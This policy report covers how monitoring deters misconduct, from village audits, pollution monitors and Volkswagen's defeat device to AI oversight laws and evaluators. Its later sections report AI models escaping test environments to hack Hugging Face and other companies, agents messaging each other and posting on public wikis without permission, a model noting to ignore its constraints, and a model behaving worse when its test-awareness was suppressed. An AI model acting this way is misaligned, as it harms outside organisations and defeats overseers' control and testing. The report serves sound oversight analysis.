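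Across all the audited villages, almost 20% of the money was still missing, although this estimate depends on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose. Audited villages also gave more jobs to officials' relatives, a practice the auditors did not check for. Olken suspected that nepotism was replacing some of the theft, but he couldn't rule out that relatives were more reliable workers.

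The average result for the invitations may understate what citizens can do. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that citizen participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit. It had no effect where an audit was guaranteed, perhaps because people left the checking to the auditors. If so, public scrutiny is most useful where official monitoring is weakest, and adding an official monitor may lead citizens to do less checking themselves.

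### Publicising a fine

In Indonesia, publicity made up for rare prosecutions, while American workplace inspectors have combined publicity with fines. In 2009 the workplace safety agency OSHA adopted a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the fines from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces with fines just below the cutoff had similar violations to those just above it but were less likely to appear in a press release, so the two groups can be compared fairly.

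*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how other employers reacted. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. An earlier draft (Johnson, 2017) estimated 40 or more, so the number depends heavily on the method. The draft also found about half as many inspections prompted by deaths or other very serious accidents.

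Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their workers would react to bad publicity. In the draft, violations fell sharply where unions were strong and did not fall where they were weak. Strong unions put workers in a position to use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those OSHA had publicised, which suggests that managers were not simply responding to a perceived crackdown on the publicised kinds.

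The study estimates the effect of publicising fines near the $40,000 cutoff, and the effect may differ for much smaller or larger fines. Employers on both sides of the cutoff had also been inspected and fined, so the study can't show what OSHA's press releases would achieve without inspectors. It does show that publicity can greatly extend the effect of a punishment. For AI, this suggests that a regulator with a small staff should publicise each case in detail, since other developers may respond too. But someone still has to be able to impose consequences on a developer for bad publicity, as workers in strong unions could on their employers.

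### When the monitor is off

Firms and officials can also respond to monitoring by behaving well only while someone is watching. Many American air monitors collect particles on filters, which is expensive, so the EPA lets some sites measure only every sixth day. It publishes the dates in advance. If a county's readings exceed the national limits, its factories face stricter rules and its government can lose federal highway money.

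*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites where air was monitored one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit. There was no gap near sites monitored every day.

When a monitor closed permanently, pollution rose on the days when it would have been measuring and barely changed on other days. This suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days. Local governments may have helped, since cities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were on.

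Zou also examined more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants. Most followed the same six-day calendar, but no legal limit applied to their readings, and pollution around them did not fall on monitored days. Polluters changed their behaviour on monitored days only where a bad reading could lead to a penalty. The monitors without legal limits might still have lowered pollution equally on all days, which this comparison would miss.

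The satellite passes once a day, in the morning, and can't identify who reduced emissions. The average gap is also small. Still, more frequent measurement is a fairly clear remedy, since sites that measured every third day showed almost no gap. According to EPA figures from 1993, daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measurement every sixth day.

The people who run monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of suspect monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers could exploit predictable checks in a similar way. If an evaluator announces months ahead when it will inspect a company's internal safeguards, the company can put extra staff on them the week of the inspection.

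### How Volkswagen got caught

Volkswagen built this kind of evasion into diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2008. Their software recognised the conditions of the official laboratory test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Penalties under US law were already severe, but the official test could not detect the violation, so *p* was close to zero.

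The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. In 2013 the engineers drove three cars around California with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. The council published the results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating.

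The EPA and California's air regulator then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much.

Carmakers need a certificate that a new model meets emission standards before they can sell it in the United States. The two regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars until it explained the difference. In September 2015, while it was still unable to sell the new models, the company admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties, on top of a much larger sum for buying back cars and reducing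 pollution.

An outside group with no legal power made the discovery, which regulators might have missed for years longer. But for 16 months after publication, Volkswagen responded to the evidence with excuses. It gave in when its silence began to cost it sales, well before any court had fined it. Regulators did not have to prove fraud first, because Volkswagen needed their approval and had to show that its cars complied.

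### Mild measures backed by severe ones

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes how a regulator can combine persuasion and punishment. In its "enforcement pyramid", the regulator first tries advice and persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator should need harsher measures less often, with most cases ending at the bottom.

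The argument for starting with persuasion and keeping punishment in reserve is that firms have mixed motives. Starting with punishment can antagonise managers who would have complied willingly, and it wastes money on court cases. But if an authority can only persuade, less scrupulous firms have little reason to listen. On this view, mild measures work because both the authority and the firm know that harsher ones could follow.

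The threat of a severe penalty is not enough if firms don't expect the authority to use intermediate measures. In Gujarat, moderate polluters seldom faced severe measures, and more truthful audits did not reduce their pollution. Volkswagen's regulators, by contrast, escalated from questions to a recall, then to new tests, and then to withholding approval.

An AI regulator whose only power was to shut down a leading developer would struggle to make the threat credible. Thousands of businesses might depend on the company's models, and politicians would probably intervene. Smaller powers, such as delaying one release or restricting one use, would be easier to exercise and therefore deter developers more in practice.

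### The smallest useful powers

A body that monitors AI developers could probably achieve a good deal if it had the power to demand records, punish false statements, choose the auditor and halt an activity.

The power to demand records is useful even when the records are ordinary paperwork. In the villages Olken studied, projects that scored better on the auditors' administrative checks had less money missing. But officials could often escape punishment by keeping poor records. The law should therefore require developers to keep specified records, such as the full results of safety tests, and penalise those that don't.

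A penalty for false statements makes the records more trustworthy. Gujarat could already bar auditors who lied, but this threat had little effect until somebody repeated their measurements. An AI regulator could likewise rerun a random sample of a developer's tests without saying in advance which ones. The fine also has to exceed what a company could gain by lying, and the cap of $1 million per violation in California's SB 53 probably doesn't.

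If the authority chooses the auditor, the developer can't hire a lenient one. The authority can fund the audits with a levy on developers, as long as the auditor's income doesn't depend on the verdict. But random assignment requires several competent auditors, and few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as is likely with AI.

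Monitors can have conflicts of interest even when those they monitor do not choose them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms, not chosen by the cities, ran the pollution monitors. Some cities bought other things from the firm assigned to them, and pollution dropped around the time they signed these contracts, possibly because the firms were doing their new customers a favour. An AI auditor should therefore not be allowed to sell the developer anything else, or to take a job there soon after the audit.

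The power to halt an activity matters most when a developer ignores the other three powers. It can be narrow. The law might let the authority delay a release only if the developer withholds records, gives false ones or breaks its own safety framework, and only until the developer fixes the problem. A quick appeal to a court would protect developers from arbitrary delays. A delay would cost the developer money, which would give it a reason to answer questions, as Volkswagen eventually did.

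One body doesn't need to hold all four powers. Dividing them between separate bodies, as NASA and the FAA do with pilots' reports, could encourage engineers at AI companies to report mistakes.

### When punishment comes too late

Fines and lawsuits after a disaster can't deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and releasing its new model carries a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so even if punishment is certain, its expected penalty is only $1 billion. If proper safeguards cost $5 billion, a company that cares only about money will skip them, although they would be well worth the price to everyone else.

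Larger fines can't solve this, because the company has nothing more to pay with. The threat of prison might influence its managers, but only if they expect a disaster and think prosecutors could prove their guilt. A penalty for the unsafe release itself works better, since the authority can impose it whether or not a disaster follows. In the example, if the company were sure to be fined $6 billion for releasing the model without safeguards, the safeguards would be the cheaper choice.

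Even that fine would not deter everyone. A developer that believes its model is safe will not expect to pay it. A company close to bankruptcy may gamble on a release that could save it. The authority may be unable to fine thieves who steal a model or a foreign group that downloads a published one.

Where the harm would be irreversible, as in a pandemic, no later penalty can help. The authority has to require tests and security measures before the dangerous step, and stop the release or training run if they are inadequate. Monitoring has to be fast as well as accurate. Regulators could spend 16 months questioning Volkswagen because each extra month added a limited amount of pollution. With a model that anyone can download and copy, regulators might have only the days or weeks before its release.

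## Who watches AI developers today, and what can they see?

In 2021, governments had little capacity to measure AI themselves. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that they build some. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would be monitoring. They thought facial recognition and faked videos had caught officials off guard because governments learned about AI mainly from occasional meetings of experts. They wanted governments to have regular figures on AI, as they do on inflation.

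### What governments were supposed to measure

Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking four main things:

- how systems already on sale behave, for instance whether they work equally well for everyone
- which areas of research are progressing fastest, according to publications and standard tests
- who controls the computing power, data and skilled people that AI development needs
- where businesses use AI, and what harm it has caused

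Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that several companies' systems performed differently depending on a person's gender and skin type, and IBM improved its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously to catch updates that made a system worse. Companies would also have a reason to fix problems before the next results came out.

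Measuring computing power could give an earlier warning. The abilities of language models grow fairly predictably with the computing power used to train them, so a government that knew who was using the most could guess who would soon have the most capable models. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measuring body whose results never reached the people making decisions. They recommended starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

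They proposed limiting officials to studying what any customer could buy, without asking companies for privileged access. That is enough to test a facial recognition product, but not to find out what a frontier model can do before its release or whether a company's own staff are using a more capable one. Most arrangements governments have made since then are meant to obtain at least some of this inside information.

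### What California can see

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires AI developers to supply information. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the Act's computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

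However, the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company with an undemanding framework can comply easily, and any further promises give the state more to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

The frameworks cover "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

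A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. In addition, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule.

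Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the Act limits to four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

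The definition leaves out most near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. By contrast, the EU's code of practice asks companies to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. A model that got out of a test and broke into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, would not automatically meet California's definition. Aviation regulators learned a great deal from pilots' near misses. California has largely given up this kind of information about AI, although developers can report more than the law requires.

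A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Most of this information stays confidential. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, using only anonymised and combined information. Readers will probably learn how many incidents occurred and roughly what kind, but not which company was responsible, so the figures put little pressure on any one developer.

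Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't require them to send that version to the state, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in an investigation.

Employees might reveal what a summary leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel,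 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. But these protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if it fails to.

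Under SB 53, California relies on what developers write about themselves, and false statements carry a small fine. The law gives no agency the power to test a model, inspect a company or delay a release.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill's duties were too broad and not specific enough, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the required frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's.

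The two states differ more in who monitors developers. New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules as well as enforce the law, so it could ask for better information without waiting for the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, also stresses this rulemaking power.

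Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making it the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must register with the state from 2027, but they do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

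The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes protections against dishonest audits. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents and employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

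The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois requires neither the random assignment nor the repeat checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. A developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. State officials can ask for the audit report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

The audit's scope is also narrow. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that auditors check whether a company meets its own standards. If those standards allow a dangerous release, an auditor could truthfully report that the company complied.

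Illinois is stricter than California about speed and repeated violations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, and each violation after the first can cost them up to $3 million. Both states define an incident the same way, so most near misses still don't count. Illinois will also charge developers fees to cover its costs, which should make it easier to hire staff.

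### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers over general-purpose models than any American state. It receives reports under the code of practice. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents from any provider covered by the AI Act and fine a company for a misleading answer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company complies, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

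The Commission can then require safeguards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

The office soon used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers,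 and appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the EU found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If Constantin's account is right, it shows the practical value of having formal powers to use when voluntary disclosure falls short.

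Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who think this exempts the incidents. However, the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a court might have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the model gets out. The exemption is also less likely to protect a company whose model was already on sale.

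Staffing and procedure may limit the office as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, the Commission was still drafting its procedure for fines. The draft would give it five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would give officials time to build a solid case, but ten years is a very long time in AI.

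The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the office a formal alert if they think a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation, so outsiders can prompt one even if officials have not noticed the danger.

### Government laboratories that need permission

The UK has one of the most experienced government teams for testing frontier models, but no law obliges developers to work with it. The government set up the team as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Developers let the institute test some models before release, and sometimes provide versions with fewer safeguards so that its staff can measure what a model can do. The institute tells the developer what it finds and publishes selected results.

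The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covered tests of more than 30 models. The testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Such results help developers and governments, but the institute can't make a company fix a weakness or wait for the tests to finish.

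The United States has a similar centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. The centre can't demand that access or block a release.

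CAISI doesn't need permission to study models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Companies that release their models' weights are easier to criticise, because they can't negotiate over what testers see and publish as companies with private models can.

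### Independent evaluators

METR can test released models like any other customer, but it needs the developer's agreement for anything more. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR early access and answered questions about how it had trained the model, but OpenAI staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, so it has less reason to please them than a hired auditor would, though it still has some because it depends on them for access.

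Outside evaluators have gained deeper access to AI developers. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company. That month METR also published its assessment of research at Anthropic, with the company's redactions. Both companies let outsiders examine activities that no customer could have seen, but on terms the companies had accepted.

Epoch AI, another nonprofit, learns a lot about AI developers without asking them for information. It estimates how much computing power companies use to train models, runs standard tests on released models and tracks the construction of data centres through satellite images and building permits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do something close to this. They also predicted that if governments did not measure AI themselves, private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. Epoch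 had a problem of this kind with FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the questions and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until after it had launched the test.

### Scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of two indices that compare AI developers, gives a company up to 100 points for disclosing such things as its training data, computing power and safety tests. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

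Some of these changes come from the method. In 2024 the researchers let companies supply previously unpublished information, which helped raise scores. In 2025 they replaced many of the questions with harder ones and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the industry became much more secretive, but Meta and Mistral, which were in both editions, lost around half their points or more.

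The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. A panel of outside experts grades companies on published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since the July edition, but no company in either edition scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

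Because the institute also campaigns, readers have reason to check its grades against the evidence it publishes. A more general weakness is that both indices rely mainly on what companies disclose. A company with excellent safeguards could score badly because it publishes little, and a company could raise its score by writing impressive documents without becoming any safer. The scores are therefore better evidence of which companies let outsiders check them than of which companies are safe.

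### Incident databases and scientific panels

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI harm, mostly from the news. Soon after it launched in 2020, Whittlestone and Clark cited it as a model for national monitoring. The database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches news articles automatically.

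The rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. Readers can't use the counts to distinguish between these explanations without a measure of how much people use AI. Editors also can't record an incident that a company keeps to itself. The databases, like NASA's collection of pilots' reports, are most useful for learning what kinds of harm occur.

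Scientific panels, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, try to make sense of this evidence. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate 40-member panel to publish a yearly assessment. Neither panel inspects companies, so both depend on what developers and outside evaluators have made available. They are useful because they tell governments where researchers agree, which can shorten arguments about the facts.

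| Watcher | What it sees | Whose permission it needs | What it can compel | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks, test summaries, serious incidents | None | Reports, backed by fines | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
| Illinois (from 2028) | The same, plus redacted audits | None | Reports and a yearly audit | Anonymised yearly figures from 2029 |
| EU AI Office | Company documents, and models it evaluates | None | Information, access, safeguards, withdrawal | Little so far about individual companies |
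| UK AI Security Institute | Some models before release | Developers' | Nothing | Selected results |
| CAISI | Some models before release; any downloadable model | Developers', except for downloadable models | Nothing | Selected results |
| METR | Released models; some models and systems inside companies | Developers', except for released models | Nothing | Reports, sometimes redacted |
| Epoch AI | Released models, public data, satellite images | None for most of its work | Nothing | Most of its data |
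| The two indices | Published documents and companies' answers | Developers', for the answers | Nothing | Scores and reasons |
| Incident databases | News and submitted reports | None | Nothing | Individual incidents |

### What the watchers miss

Most of these watchers learn about a model when its developer releases it or is about to. But companies use new models internally first, often to write code and do AI research, and may keep some private for months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that governments require developers to report their models' abilities, any incidents, and how much computing hardware they have. It also recommends that governments pay particular attention to how well AI can automate AI research, because they would need to act before such automation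 got far.

The summaries of risks from internal use that California requires are a start, but developers write them and don't have to include the underlying test results. The summaries can also go out of date quickly. At the latest rate METR has estimated, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by nearly 80% between quarterly summaries.

A watcher that depends on permission can also lose access when it matters most. A company has the strongest reason to refuse when it expects an embarrassing result or is racing a competitor to release a model. Instead of refusing openly, it could hand over a model a few days before release, too late for a proper evaluation, and still say that outsiders had tested it. Governments can also reverse earlier policies, as President Trump did when he revoked the 2023 reporting order, and a later government could redirect or close a laboratory that isn't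 established in law.

Even a watcher with full access may lack a good test, because tests become outdated quickly. When Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. About a year later, the best models solved around 40% of the main set. *The Closing Window* says that standard tests often miss important abilities, and that researchers have only begun to work out in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators could write harder tests in advance, but long tasks are expensive to create and to check against human experts.

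Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an official test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated safety evaluation. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was in a test, it sometimes behaved worse. Its good behaviour in the original tests was therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. This doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, since it may have learned to be cautious in unusual situations.

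The AI equivalent of a road test is to make tests more like ordinary work and to check what models do in real use. Evaluators can make tests somewhat more realistic from outside the company. To check real use, they need the developer's records of how its staff and other people use the model. To repeat Anthropic's experiment, they would also need access to the model's internal workings.

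## What did public exposure of the 2026 AI incidents change?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of a restricted environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. No regulator uncovered the Hugging Face intrusion and no authority ordered OpenAI to admit it, so the aftermath is a rough test of what publicity can do in AI. OpenAI disclosed more and officials began to use powers they already had, but outsiders gained no lasting right to see inside the companies.

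### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face caught the intrusion on its own and stopped it days before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, according to KQED. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

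OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw models passing messages to each other and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. In early July the models' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not grasp how serious the messages were, and testing resumed after repairs.

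| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who found or revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, internally |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent has broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The agent came from OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, internally |
| 21 July | The same fact becomes public | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The models also used accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
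| 30 July to September | Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems | The companies |
| 26 August | OpenAI missed early warnings | OpenAI |
| 4 September | OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on a public wiki | Independent researchers |
| 16 September | Six more cases of unexpected behaviour | OpenAI |
| 30 September | OpenAI has notified 100 outside organisations | OpenAI |

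Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI deserves for tracing the attack. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that it identified its own models only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI stresses that its own security alert started the investigation. Both accounts can be true, because the 19 July alert concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

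Outsiders also filled gaps in what OpenAI published. OpenAI's July update did not name the four other services (OpenAI, 2026), but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that one was Modal, a cloud computing company (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI itself named Modal in August.

Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. Meta confirmed an intrusion in August, and Google did so in September (The Indian Express, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). OpenAI's admission probably encouraged the others to search their own records. It also made admitting an incident less damaging, since a company attracts less attention when another has already done so. But some of these disclosures might have come anyway.

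### The incident OpenAI did not announce

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It had kept quiet for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

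Other researchers soon found traces elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents were helping each other with a question about cancer statistics.

Comparing the two cases gives the best evidence that publicity affected what OpenAI disclosed. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so once OpenAI knew it was responsible, staying silent would have been risky. The wiki had no security team to raise the alarm, and OpenAI said nothing about that incident until outsiders did.

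A more innocent explanation is that messages on a wiki hardly anyone used may have seemed trivial beside a break-in. OpenAI also says it first saw the Hugging Face case mainly as a security problem and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended. But neither point explains why OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode one day after the researchers' report.

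On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing misalignment and published six more cases from training and testing. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its usual constraints. An analyst quoted by Chan called the procedure a step in the right direction but pointed out that it was still internal and voluntary.

OpenAI was also notifying affected organisations directly, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On 30 September it said it had sent 100 notices, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. That figure covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations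 receive warnings* (2026).

When OpenAI notifies an organisation that had not detected an incident, the organisation can repair the damage and change its passwords. The public learns much less because OpenAI removes the names from its published summaries. People outside the company also cannot tell how many cases it has yet to find.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

Since January, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers, including San Francisco-based OpenAI, to report critical safety incidents. But state officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

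Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and stolen data and passwords don't count as harm by themselves.

The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, does not require an injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's models broke out during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which supports the state's position.

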